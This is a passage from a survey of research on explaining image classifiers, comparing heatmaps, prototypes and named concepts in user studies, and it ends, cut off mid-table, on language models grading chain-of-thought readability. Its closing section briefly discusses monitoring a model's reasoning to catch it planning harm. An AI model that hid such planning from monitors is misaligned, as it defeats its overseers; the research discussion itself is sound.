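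| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly on the huskies, while the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes.

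The scores exaggerate the difference between the first two tasks. People who studied leaves without explanations were already right about 75% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM scored on the huskies. A fairer comparison is the share of errors each method removed, which was about 54% for Grad-CAM on the huskies and about 39% for the gradient on the leaves.

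### "Where" without "what"

Colin and colleagues considered why heatmaps might have failed on the foxes. Unfaithful maps don't seem to be the reason, since the maps that scored best on a standard faithfulness measure tended, if anything, to be less useful. Complexity doesn't seem to explain the failure either. Simpler maps, measured by how far software could compress them, were more useful on the huskies, but the fox maps were no more complicated than the others.

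The third reason fitted the results better. The researchers used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the regions the maps highlighted in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the maps were. A heatmap shows only where the evidence is, which may be enough when it highlights snow for one class and grass for the other. When it highlights a fox's ear for both, the reader can't tell whether the classifier is using the ear's size, edge or colour.

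This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how familiar the pictures were. Something other than similar-looking regions may have made the foxes hard. For example, the network's mistakes might follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples, in which case naming the evidence would not help either. The experiment shows that heatmaps can fail, but it did not test whether concept explanations would have helped.

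### Patches from other photographs

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared different forms of explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. Two of the methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs. A prototype is larger than a pixel and often shows something recognisable, such as a wing, but it has no name.

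In the main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four possible predictions and an explanation for each, and picked the prediction they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Method | Picked the correct prediction out of four | Rejected a wrong prediction |
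|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 71.2% | 32.8% |
| BagNet (heatmap) | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| ProtoPNet (prototypes) | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| ProtoTree (prototypes) | 33.8% | 37.2% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |

The first column covers only photographs the model had classified correctly. Grad-CAM has a clear lead in that column but comes last in the second. The gap between the two heatmap methods in the first column is also larger than the gap between Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, so the form of the explanation can't be the only thing that mattered.

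The comparison isn't a fair test of which form of explanation helps more, because participants were judging different models. Grad-CAM explained an ordinary network, while each of the other methods explained its own classifier. The displays and tasks also differed. ProtoPNet explains each prediction with ten prototypes and their heatmaps, scores and weights, but Kim and colleagues left out most of this because it had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. People using ProtoTree saw most of the decisions already made and completed only the last two, which is a different task from choosing between four heatmaps.

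Colin and colleagues object to such simplification because a comparison should also measure complexity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) adds that the study hid how strongly each prototype matched and separated the prototypes by class, which many of these classifiers don't do. Both objections are reasonable, but if the study had shown everything, a poor result could have come from the amount of material rather than the use of prototypes.

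### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested automatically discovered concepts on pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs set towards the middle of its body, and Stretchy has them further out. In the training pictures, colour and the roundness of the blocks also gave some clue to the species. The network relied mainly on the legs, then on colour, then on roundness. Background and posture had no consistent effect on its answers.

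Each of 240 people saw one of three displays, which all contained the same number of pictures. The first sorted 50 pictures into five columns by how certain the network was. The second showed counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's answer changed. The third showed rows of pictures for each concept, with the relevant regions highlighted. Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

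| Display | People analysed | All five attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Sorted pictures | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than sorted pictures overall. They helped people notice the legs and colour, but slight changes in the background led some people to think the background mattered.

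The concept group did much worse than guessing, so the display must have misled people. More than 80% of them thought the background was relevant, and more than half thought the legs were irrelevant. One participant expected the system to highlight only the legs and spine if the legs mattered, but saw the whole animal highlighted every time. The true result may be worse than the table shows, because the researchers excluded people whose written answers showed they had misunderstood the task or had copied and pasted text. This removed 21 of the 80 people in the concept group but only 9 of the 80 who saw sorted pictures.

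This is strong evidence against that display, but weaker evidence against concepts in general. The concepts had no names, and each correlated only weakly with the network's output (.21 to .34). An animal's colour and the shape of its blocks also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting can't show which of them matters. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to create this difficulty and predicted that the concept group would do worse. No group saw a heatmap, which would have had the same problem, or the words "blue body", which would have avoided it.

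### What people prefer

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (*How Can I Explain This to You?*, 2020) asked people which of two explanations was better. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 people about six methods, applied to pictures, text, sound and heart recordings. For pictures, people chose the method that showed similar examples from the training data in 89.6% of the comparisons that included it. For text, they chose LIME, which highlighted words, in 70.4% of its comparisons.

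Participants did not have to predict anything, so these figures don't measure what they learned. Many of Merlin's users, for instance, liked examples but found them uninformative. Jeyakumar and colleagues used pictures only 32 pixels square, which may have made heatmaps look especially crude. None of the six methods used concepts.

Kim and colleagues instead measured preference by asking people how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones, such as self-driving cars. Participants were willing to give up accuracy for explanations, even though people in the same set of studies had accepted more than half of the wrong predictions that came with explanations.

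### Splitting a heatmap into concepts

Later methods try to show both where the evidence is and what it is. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, started from an existing heatmap method called layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LRP takes the score for a label and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

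$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here R_j is the relevance that unit j has to pass on, z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, and z_j is the sum of the contributions to unit j. If unit j has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 to the first and 2 to the second. When this process reaches the pixels, it produces a single heatmap.

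Concept Relevance Propagation, or CRP, makes a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal pattern detectors, or channels. Suppose "wolf" has a score of 8, of which 4 passes through a channel that responds to snow, 3 through one for grey fur and 1 through one for pointed ears. To make the snow heatmap, the software blocks the other two channels and passes only the 4 back to the pixels. The heatmap shows where in the image the snow channel's evidence came from, and the 4 shows how much that evidence added to the score.

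To show what the channel responds to, the software finds other pictures in which the channel contributed most to a prediction and crops them to the relevant part. Beside the map, the husky's owner might see a ski slope, a snowy roof and a white field. Achtibat and colleagues choose pictures by contribution because a channel can respond strongly to something that hardly affects the network's answer.

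They tested CRP with a network that had learned to rely on a thick black border around pictures and another that had not. Participants saw explanations of both networks' predictions for pictures with the border, and said whether the border had affected each prediction. Each of five methods had its own group of 25 people. The results for three of them were:

| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
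|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who used CRP were significantly more accurate than those who used any of the four heatmap methods, including ordinary LRP. But they rated it the least clear of the five, while LRP and Integrated Gradients got the highest clarity ratings. People who saw Integrated Gradients were also the most confident in their answers, though they were barely more accurate than guessing.

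This is a fairer comparison than the one in *HIVE*, because every group judged the same networks and answered the same question. The comparison with LRP is especially useful, since CRP divides the same kind of relevance that LRP shows. But CRP users also saw more pictures, including examples from elsewhere. The benefit could have come from dividing the heatmap, from the examples, or from having more to look at.

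Participants also knew about the border in advance, so CRP helped them check a suspicion. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that a concept-based method helped only people who had been warned about spurious signals. CRP may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues also say they chose groups of 25 so that the differences would be statistically significant. If they chose that size after seeing some of the results, the significance tests are less convincing, although the gap between CRP and Grad-CAM is large.

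### Can people recognise the concepts?

CRP leaves readers to name each channel, whereas *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts with names. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a second program looks for those features in photographs. ConEx keeps a feature if it appears in at least 15% of the class's photographs and passes a test of how well the features cover the object.

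For each feature, the software computes a concept vector from patches that show the feature and patches that show other features. It uses the vector to map where the network detects the feature in a new picture, then multiplies that map by an LRP map. An area is therefore bright only if the network detected the feature there and the area affected the network's answer.

Each feature also gets a weight, which is the share of the label's probability that is lost when the software covers that feature. If covering the ears lowers the probability of "wolf" from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps for all the features.

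In one study, 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and looked for the matching concept among five sets of example pictures. They also said which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words. Software then measured how similar the descriptions were in meaning. Ideally, people would describe the same concept in similar terms and different concepts in different terms.

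| Method | Matched the concept | Concepts recognised | Similarity for the same concept | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

MCD, like ACE, discovers concepts automatically. ConEx scored significantly better than both on every measure, so its concepts seem easier to recognise and tell apart. The matching scores are hard to interpret on their own because participants could pick up to three of the five sets. If a correct pick among three counted as a success, participants could have scored up to 60% by guessing.

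The study didn't test whether participants could predict what the network would do, and it didn't compare ConEx with heatmaps. A person could match the concept "floppy ears" perfectly without knowing whether the network relies on ears. Participants in a related test rated how well the concepts corresponded to their class, giving an average of 8.5 out of 10. That rating measures how plausible the concepts seem to people, not how faithfully they reflect what the network relies on.

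If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, ConEx might never list snow as a concept for "wolf", because it favours features that cover the object. Its explanation would then consist of ears, fur and muzzle. Elisha and colleagues suggest that using concepts that make sense to people may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on explanations, but here that would hide the correlation from the owner.

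### A face in 24 strokes

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) shows concepts as a drawing. Its main example is a network that recognises facial expressions from muscle movements, such as raised eyebrows or a dropped jaw. The software makes a heatmap for each movement and uses it to select lines from the photograph. It then draws 24 curved strokes and adjusts them until the drawing resembles both the photograph and the predicted expression, as measured by another AI model.

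In one experiment, 176 people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then chose one of six expressions and up to three muscle movements. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the network's label more often with the sketches than with the photographs, perhaps because a photograph has too much detail to take in so quickly. With more time, they identified more muscle movements from the sketches than from any other display except the original photograph, and plain heatmaps did worst.

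The plain heatmaps were unlikely to help, because participants saw them without the face underneath. Nineteen people thought aloud while looking at the displays, and they generally found these heatmaps unhelpful. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the highlighted parts of the face visible, which they considered unfair to the other displays because it revealed some of the photograph. But people normally see a heatmap over its photograph, so this is the more realistic comparison. The visible parts made the heatmap easier to interpret, although people still identified fewer muscle movements from it than from the sketches.

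The task was also easier than predicting the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues asked which expression each picture conveyed, and the software had already adjusted the sketches to resemble the network's answer. If the network mistook a sad face for a happy one, the adjustment would tend to make the drawing look happier, whatever had caused the mistake. A viewer could name the network's answer immediately without learning how the network reached it. The results show that a sketch can convey an expression quickly, but they are weak evidence that it explains the network's answer.

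In a smaller study with ten people, the researchers drew the sketches over photographs of skin lesions. Participants generally found line drawings more helpful than heatmaps, which blurred the lesion's edge. But one said the more complex lines took time to understand.

### Changing one thing at a time

None of these studies gave one group a heatmap and another group the line "mostly snow, a little ear shape", then asked both to predict the same classifier's output. The border experiment with CRP comes closest, and concepts did better in it, but they were unnamed and came with extra pictures. The poor results for prototypes and for the block animals' concepts don't answer the question either, because the prototype results involved different models and the block-animal study had no heatmap group.

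A better experiment would start with one classifier whose rule the researchers know and compute all the explanations from the same scores. The researchers could then compare versions that differ in only one respect:

| Comparison | Held fixed | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Five small patches or five whole objects | Number of parts | Grain |
| Five small patches or fifty | Grain | Number of parts |
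| Five highlighted objects, with or without names | Map | Naming the evidence |
| Five names, with or without a map | Words | Showing where the evidence is |

Five small patches usually account for less of a classifier's output than five whole objects, so objects might do better in a comparison only because they leave less out. Researchers could avoid this problem by building a classifier that responds to small marks, such as a tag on a collar. The patch around the tag and the outline of the whole collar would then account for the same share of the output.

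All participants would study the same pictures for the same length of time, then predict the AI's decisions on new pictures without seeing explanations for them, as in Colin and colleagues' experiment. Two baseline groups would study the pictures with either no explanations or uninformative ones. Participants would also rate how clear the explanations were, but the researchers would report those ratings separately from the predictions.

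The experiment should include one task in which the important regions look different, such as snow and grass, and another in which they look alike, such as two kinds of fox ear. If Colin and colleagues are right that heatmaps fail because they don't show what the model sees in a region, adding names should help readers a lot with the ears but little with the snow. If names make no difference to the ears, that missing information would be a poor explanation for why heatmaps fail on the foxes.

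## Does a concept mean the same to the reader and the model?

Naming the evidence helps a reader only if the name fits what the classifier responds to. An owner who reads "snow" understands the word at once, but it would be misleading for the original husky classifier, which also responded to light backgrounds. Because the word is familiar, the owner may stop investigating too early, whereas a heatmap would at least leave them wondering what the bright patch means.

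Most concept methods take their words from the labels people have given to pictures. Software looks for a match between those labels and the network's activations or answers. The explanation reads as plain English even when the best match is poor.

### One network, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose tick-box study tested how many concepts readers can handle, also examined where the concepts come from. They explained a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene twice, each time with a different collection of pictures in which people had marked objects and parts. ADE20k has 19,733 pictures and Pascal has 10,103. Researchers call such a collection a probe dataset, and it usually differs from the network's training pictures.

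The first method they tried fits a weighted list of concepts to the network's answers. These were the top concepts for four scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
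| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A reader can easily see that "plaything, road" is an odd explanation for a hockey arena. The legislative chamber example is more worrying because both lists sound reasonable, so a reader who saw only one would have no reason to doubt it.

A method can choose only from the labels in its collection, so if the right word is missing, it has to use another. The collections also differ in how often they show an object. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, which may be why "dog" appeared in the explanation for the corn field.

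A second method, NetDissect, gives each of a network's units the label that best matches the areas where the unit is active. The researchers labelled 123 units using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels from each. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Some units respond to several unrelated things, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other. Many of the labels were also weak matches. "Pool table" scored 0.069 out of 1, and the threshold was 0.04.

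For the third method, TCAV, the researchers used each collection to compute a vector for each of 32 concepts. They then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was about 0.08, and for "bag" it was 0.006. Yet most of the vectors were good at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Both "bag" vectors may pick up real signs of a bag, since a layer with hundreds of numbers can have many directions that separate the same pictures. But a reader who learns that "bag" raised the score for a label can't tell which direction the software tested.

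Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to pictures like those in the probe dataset, and they advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data. That is sensible for most networks, but it would not help the husky's owner much. In pictures like those the classifier was trained on, "snow" and "wolf" would always occur together, so a method that relies on correlations could not tell which of them the classifier was using.

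### Is a toilet easier to recognise than a bathroom?

An explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network detects the bed first and infers the room from it. That order is doubtful if beds are harder for the network to detect than bedrooms.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks pictures containing the concept above pictures without it, and adjusted the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

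One explanation of "bathroom" used five concepts, and all of them scored lower than the bathroom itself:

| Bathroom | Toilet | Shower | Countertop | Bathtub | Screen door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43.3% | 39.9% | 18.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 9.6% |

The researchers looked at ten randomly chosen scenes, and for each one, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself.

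The comparison favours the scenes somewhat, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of features that a network had learned for another purpose. (Features from a network trained on scenes gave similar results.) A network could also use a toilet to recognise a bathroom when the toilet is in plain view, and rely on other cues when it isn't. So the low scores don't prove that these explanations are false. But a network that recognises bathrooms so much better than screen doors probably doesn't rely on screen doors to identify bathrooms. More likely, the two often appear together and the explanation method picked up the correlation.

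Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the label. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Readers can't apply this test themselves from the concepts' names, because "screen door" and "toilet" are equally easy to read.

### Trespassers on the railway

Even if an explanation shows a model's concept accurately, the reader has to notice when the concept is bad. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) studied this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether trespassers near railway tracks were in danger. Participants saw each photograph beside five others that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way.

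The five photographs could match the original in four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, what they were doing, and the background. All five matched the original in each feature the AI used, while only two or three matched it in each feature the AI did not use.

The first three features mattered to whether someone was in danger. The background did not, since all the photographs came from one railway testing site and their backgrounds differed only in surface details. An AI that relies on such details may fail at another site, so participants should have preferred varied backgrounds. A training video had explained this principle using an AI that recognises dogs, warning that if the example pictures are too similar, the AI might not recognise anything else.

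In each of 128 trials, participants said whether the AI's decision was correct, then looked at the five photographs and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

| Feature | Mean rating when it stayed the same | Mean rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People gave higher ratings when the three relevant features were consistent, and the effect was largest for distance. The difference for background was not statistically significant. Opposing preferences could cancel out in the average, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 people, the two background ratings were less than five points apart. Another 14 preferred a constant background, and 5 preferred a varied one.

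A constant background even raised the ratings when the person's distance from the tracks varied. The effect was clearest when direction also varied and only the action stayed the same. These cases should worry a railway engineer most, because they suggest that the AI has learned to recognise the place instead of the danger.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced a hard question with an easier one. They may have judged which features matter to danger, rather than which ones the AI had used, and so ignored the background. A reader who does this overlooks the AI's use of the background because the background is irrelevant to danger, which is also why using it is a flaw. Alternatively, participants may have expected the AI to explain things as a person would, though the researchers call this speculative. A person who wants to point out one difference often keeps everything else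 the same.

The rating question leaves some doubt about how badly people misread the explanations. A participant could have suspected that the AI was using the background and still rated it highly because its decision was right. Nobody had to say which features the AI used or predict what it would do at another site, so the results can't distinguish people who missed the repetition from people who saw it and did not mind. The participants were also not specialists in railway safety or AI.

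Most of the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky experiment recognised such a flaw, but they had studied machine learning, and the explanation had isolated the snow for them. The railway participants had to notice that something repeated across six photographs full of people and tracks, and then decide that the repetition was bad. Telling them in a sentence that the background had influenced the decision might have helped more than a general warning, though the study did not test this. Real flaws may be even harder to spot, for instance when all five photographs show sunny weather but no scene repeats exactly.

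### Concepts that the network has to use

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that shows exactly how much each of its concepts contributed to a decision. The classifier has a sparse autoencoder, like the ones Chiaburu and colleagues studied, inside the network. The later layers receive only what the network can rebuild from the autoencoder's concepts, so nothing else can affect the label. Methods that extract concepts after training have to estimate how much each one mattered.

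The network also uses special layers called B-cos layers. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and adds a constant. A B-cos unit has no constant, and it shrinks its output when the inputs are a poor match for the weights:

$$\text{output} = (\hat{w} \cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x, \hat{w})\rvert^{B-1}$$

Here x is the list of inputs, ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and B sets how much a poor match between the two lowers the output. Suppose B is 2, the weights are (1, 0) and the inputs are (3, 4). The first part of the formula gives 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8. Weighting the inputs by (0.6, 0) and adding them also gives 1.8, so for this input the unit behaves like a simple weighted sum.

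A stack of such layers also reduces to one weighted sum for any picture. Software can therefore divide a label's score fully among the concepts, and each concept's activation fully among the pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, a concept that responds to yellow contributed 4.3% of the score.

Adding the concepts reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their reported contributions, the label's score fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance. This is good evidence that the reported contributions are faithful.

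The words are less reliable than the numbers, because the autoencoder doesn't name the concepts it finds. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues examined a basketball photograph that the network had labelled "volleyball" and used example pictures to describe the concepts behind the mistake. They also had software suggest three English words for each concept and picked the best one. The concept they had described as limbs became "flexible", and the one they had described as a person in a sports shirt became "rugby". A reader who saw how much "rugby" contributed to "volleyball" would have a precise figure for a concept with a misleading name.

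In a survey, 38 volunteers each rated 46 sets of ten pictures from 1 to 5 on how well each set matched a single concept that a person could understand. The instructions said that a concept could be visually clear even if it was hard to name. FaCT's concepts scored well above the individual channels of a B-cos network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the scores further, by about half a point for concepts from early layers. One concept, which responded to backgrounds, gained three points.

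Part of that gain may come from how the concepts were selected. The researchers plotted the effect only for concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without highlighting, and only about four people rated each version. Some of those concepts probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with a second group of raters, even without highlighting.

The survey also asked only whether the pictures belonged together. Nobody had to describe the concept or find it in a new picture, which Chiaburu and colleagues' participants found much harder than naming it. Some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings even with highlighting, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful concept may not be interpretable. A few concepts were active in every picture, and in the early layers accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers deleted them. It is hard to think of an ordinary word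 for something present in every photograph.

### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for a model's concepts. They give the example of a unit in a language model that OpenAI called a "sentiment neuron" in 2017 because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume the unit matches their own idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that it probably differs in ways nobody has yet worked out. The husky's owner could similarly use "snow-M" for whatever the classifier responds to at the bottom of a picture, which includes snow and pale sand.

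Hewitt and colleagues agree that a longer description in ordinary words could often serve in place of a single word, but they argue that descriptions are hard to build on. People who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to come up with "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues add that a useful word is neither too specific, like a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, nor too vague, like "thing".

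The researchers create a word by adding it to a language model's vocabulary and giving it its own list of numbers, called an embedding. They train only those numbers, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers studied what Gemma, a language model from Google, treats as a good answer. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, Gemma wrote one. When they asked for an extremely "not good" response, it refused and mentioned hazardous ingredients. This suggests that Gemma gives refusals low scores, which a user might want to know. The difference was small, though, with average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 for the two kinds of response.

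A person still has to work out what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven behaviours, such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers, and asked the model, Gemma, to describe each word or list synonyms for it. They then replaced the word in a prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

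On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples. Longer descriptions, which a second model put together from Gemma's answers, closed 83%. The first synonym closed only 25%.

Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average reply shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median reply from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because few English speakers would take it to mean "brief".

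This result exposes a weakness in the test, which passes any description that has the right effect on the model, even if a person would understand it quite differently. The seven behaviours already had simple English descriptions, so the experiment did not show that the method can convey a concept that people lack. The experiment also included no readers. The earlier position paper acknowledges that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness.

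### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did try to teach people concepts they probably lacked. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess without human knowledge and plays better than any person. Before choosing a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector v that satisfied this condition at every step t:

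$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a worse one. The vector represents something the preferred continuation has more of. Reversing the inequality finds something it has less of.

The researchers rejected most of these vectors as not worth teaching. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

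Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured how well the grandmasters predicted AlphaZero's moves.

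| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

Two puzzles for the same concept show why the concepts are hard to name. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. That weakness later let AlphaZero give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepared the sacrifice of a pawn in front of AlphaZero's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what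 the two plans have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. If understanding is an ability, the grandmaster may have gained some of it without having a name for the concept.

Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, since it rests on four people. They also say the lessons may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. For the weaker version of AlphaZero, lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. No grandmaster studied random positions, so it's unclear how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts.

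### Changing the model or teaching the reader

Developers can make a model use human concepts, as Koh and colleagues did with their bottleneck models, or try to teach readers the concepts the model already has. The first option suits people who will see only one explanation. Nobody could expect CK, for example, to study dozens of worked examples before contesting the decision about her phone contract.

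But training a unit on a human label does not guarantee that the unit responds to what people mean by the word. If a hospital's pictures of bone spurs all came from one scanner, a "bone spur" unit could learn to recognise the scanner, and a radiologist reading the familiar term would have no reason to suspect this. The low scores for bird concepts suggest that some human concepts are hard for networks to learn, so a model that has to use them may be less accurate or may apply them unreliably. A chess program restricted to established human concepts might never have found AlphaZero's queen sacrifice.

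Teaching readers the model's concepts preserves whatever the model has discovered, but it takes a lot of effort. The grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 difficult puzzles to study three or four concepts, and afterwards they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves. That effort could be worthwhile for a professional who wants to learn from a system or will use it for years, but it makes little sense for a dog owner.

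When a familiar word nearly matches the model's concept, a simpler remedy is to show the reader where the two differ. The husky's owner could see the word "snow" beside a few pictures that the classifier treats as snow, including one of a pale beach. A researcher could test whether this worked by asking the owner to predict how the classifier would label a husky on sand.

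## Can a language model judge readability for a human reader?

Testing one explanation on one reader takes a few minutes, but language models now produce far more text than people can test. Some of it describes the neurons in neural networks, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that there are too many neurons to interpret by hand. Reasoning models add more text by writing out a chain of reasoning, often thousands of words long, before they answer. Many researchers therefore ask a second language model to grade what the first one wrote.

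The grader works from a rubric, a written description of what each score means. A readability rubric in effect defines intelligibility, and researchers have written quite different ones.

### What the rubrics reward

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, wanted to know whether a person could use a model's reasoning to catch it planning something harmful. Their grader scores each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a typical person can follow the text without help, and a confused or mistaken argument can still score 4. Coverage is whether the text contains every step needed to reach the answer. A chain can be legible but leave out steps. For example, if the question asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose short sides are 3 and 4, a chain that only computes √25 = 5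 scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage.

The grader scores only chains that end in a correct answer. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule because hard problems can leave a model confused, and they did not want to mistake lack of ability for lack of clarity. But someone monitoring a model also has to read chains that end in a wrong answer, and the scores don't cover those.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a grader to compare their mathematical reasoning model with four others. The grader reads two chains of reasoning for the same problem and picks the more comprehensible one, or calls a tie. It considers whether each step follows from the last, whether the text explains why, and whether the text is free of "hallucinations", which include invented facts, wrong intermediate results and unsupported claims. It doesn't consider whether the final answer is correct.

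Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, studied models that label pictures and explain the label. Their grader gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for comprehensibility, which means simple and readable, and for conciseness, which means free of unnecessary words. False claims about the picture lower a different score. The average scores for four forms of explanation show why the separation is useful:

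| Form of explanation | Comprehensibility | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 4.95 | 4.81 |
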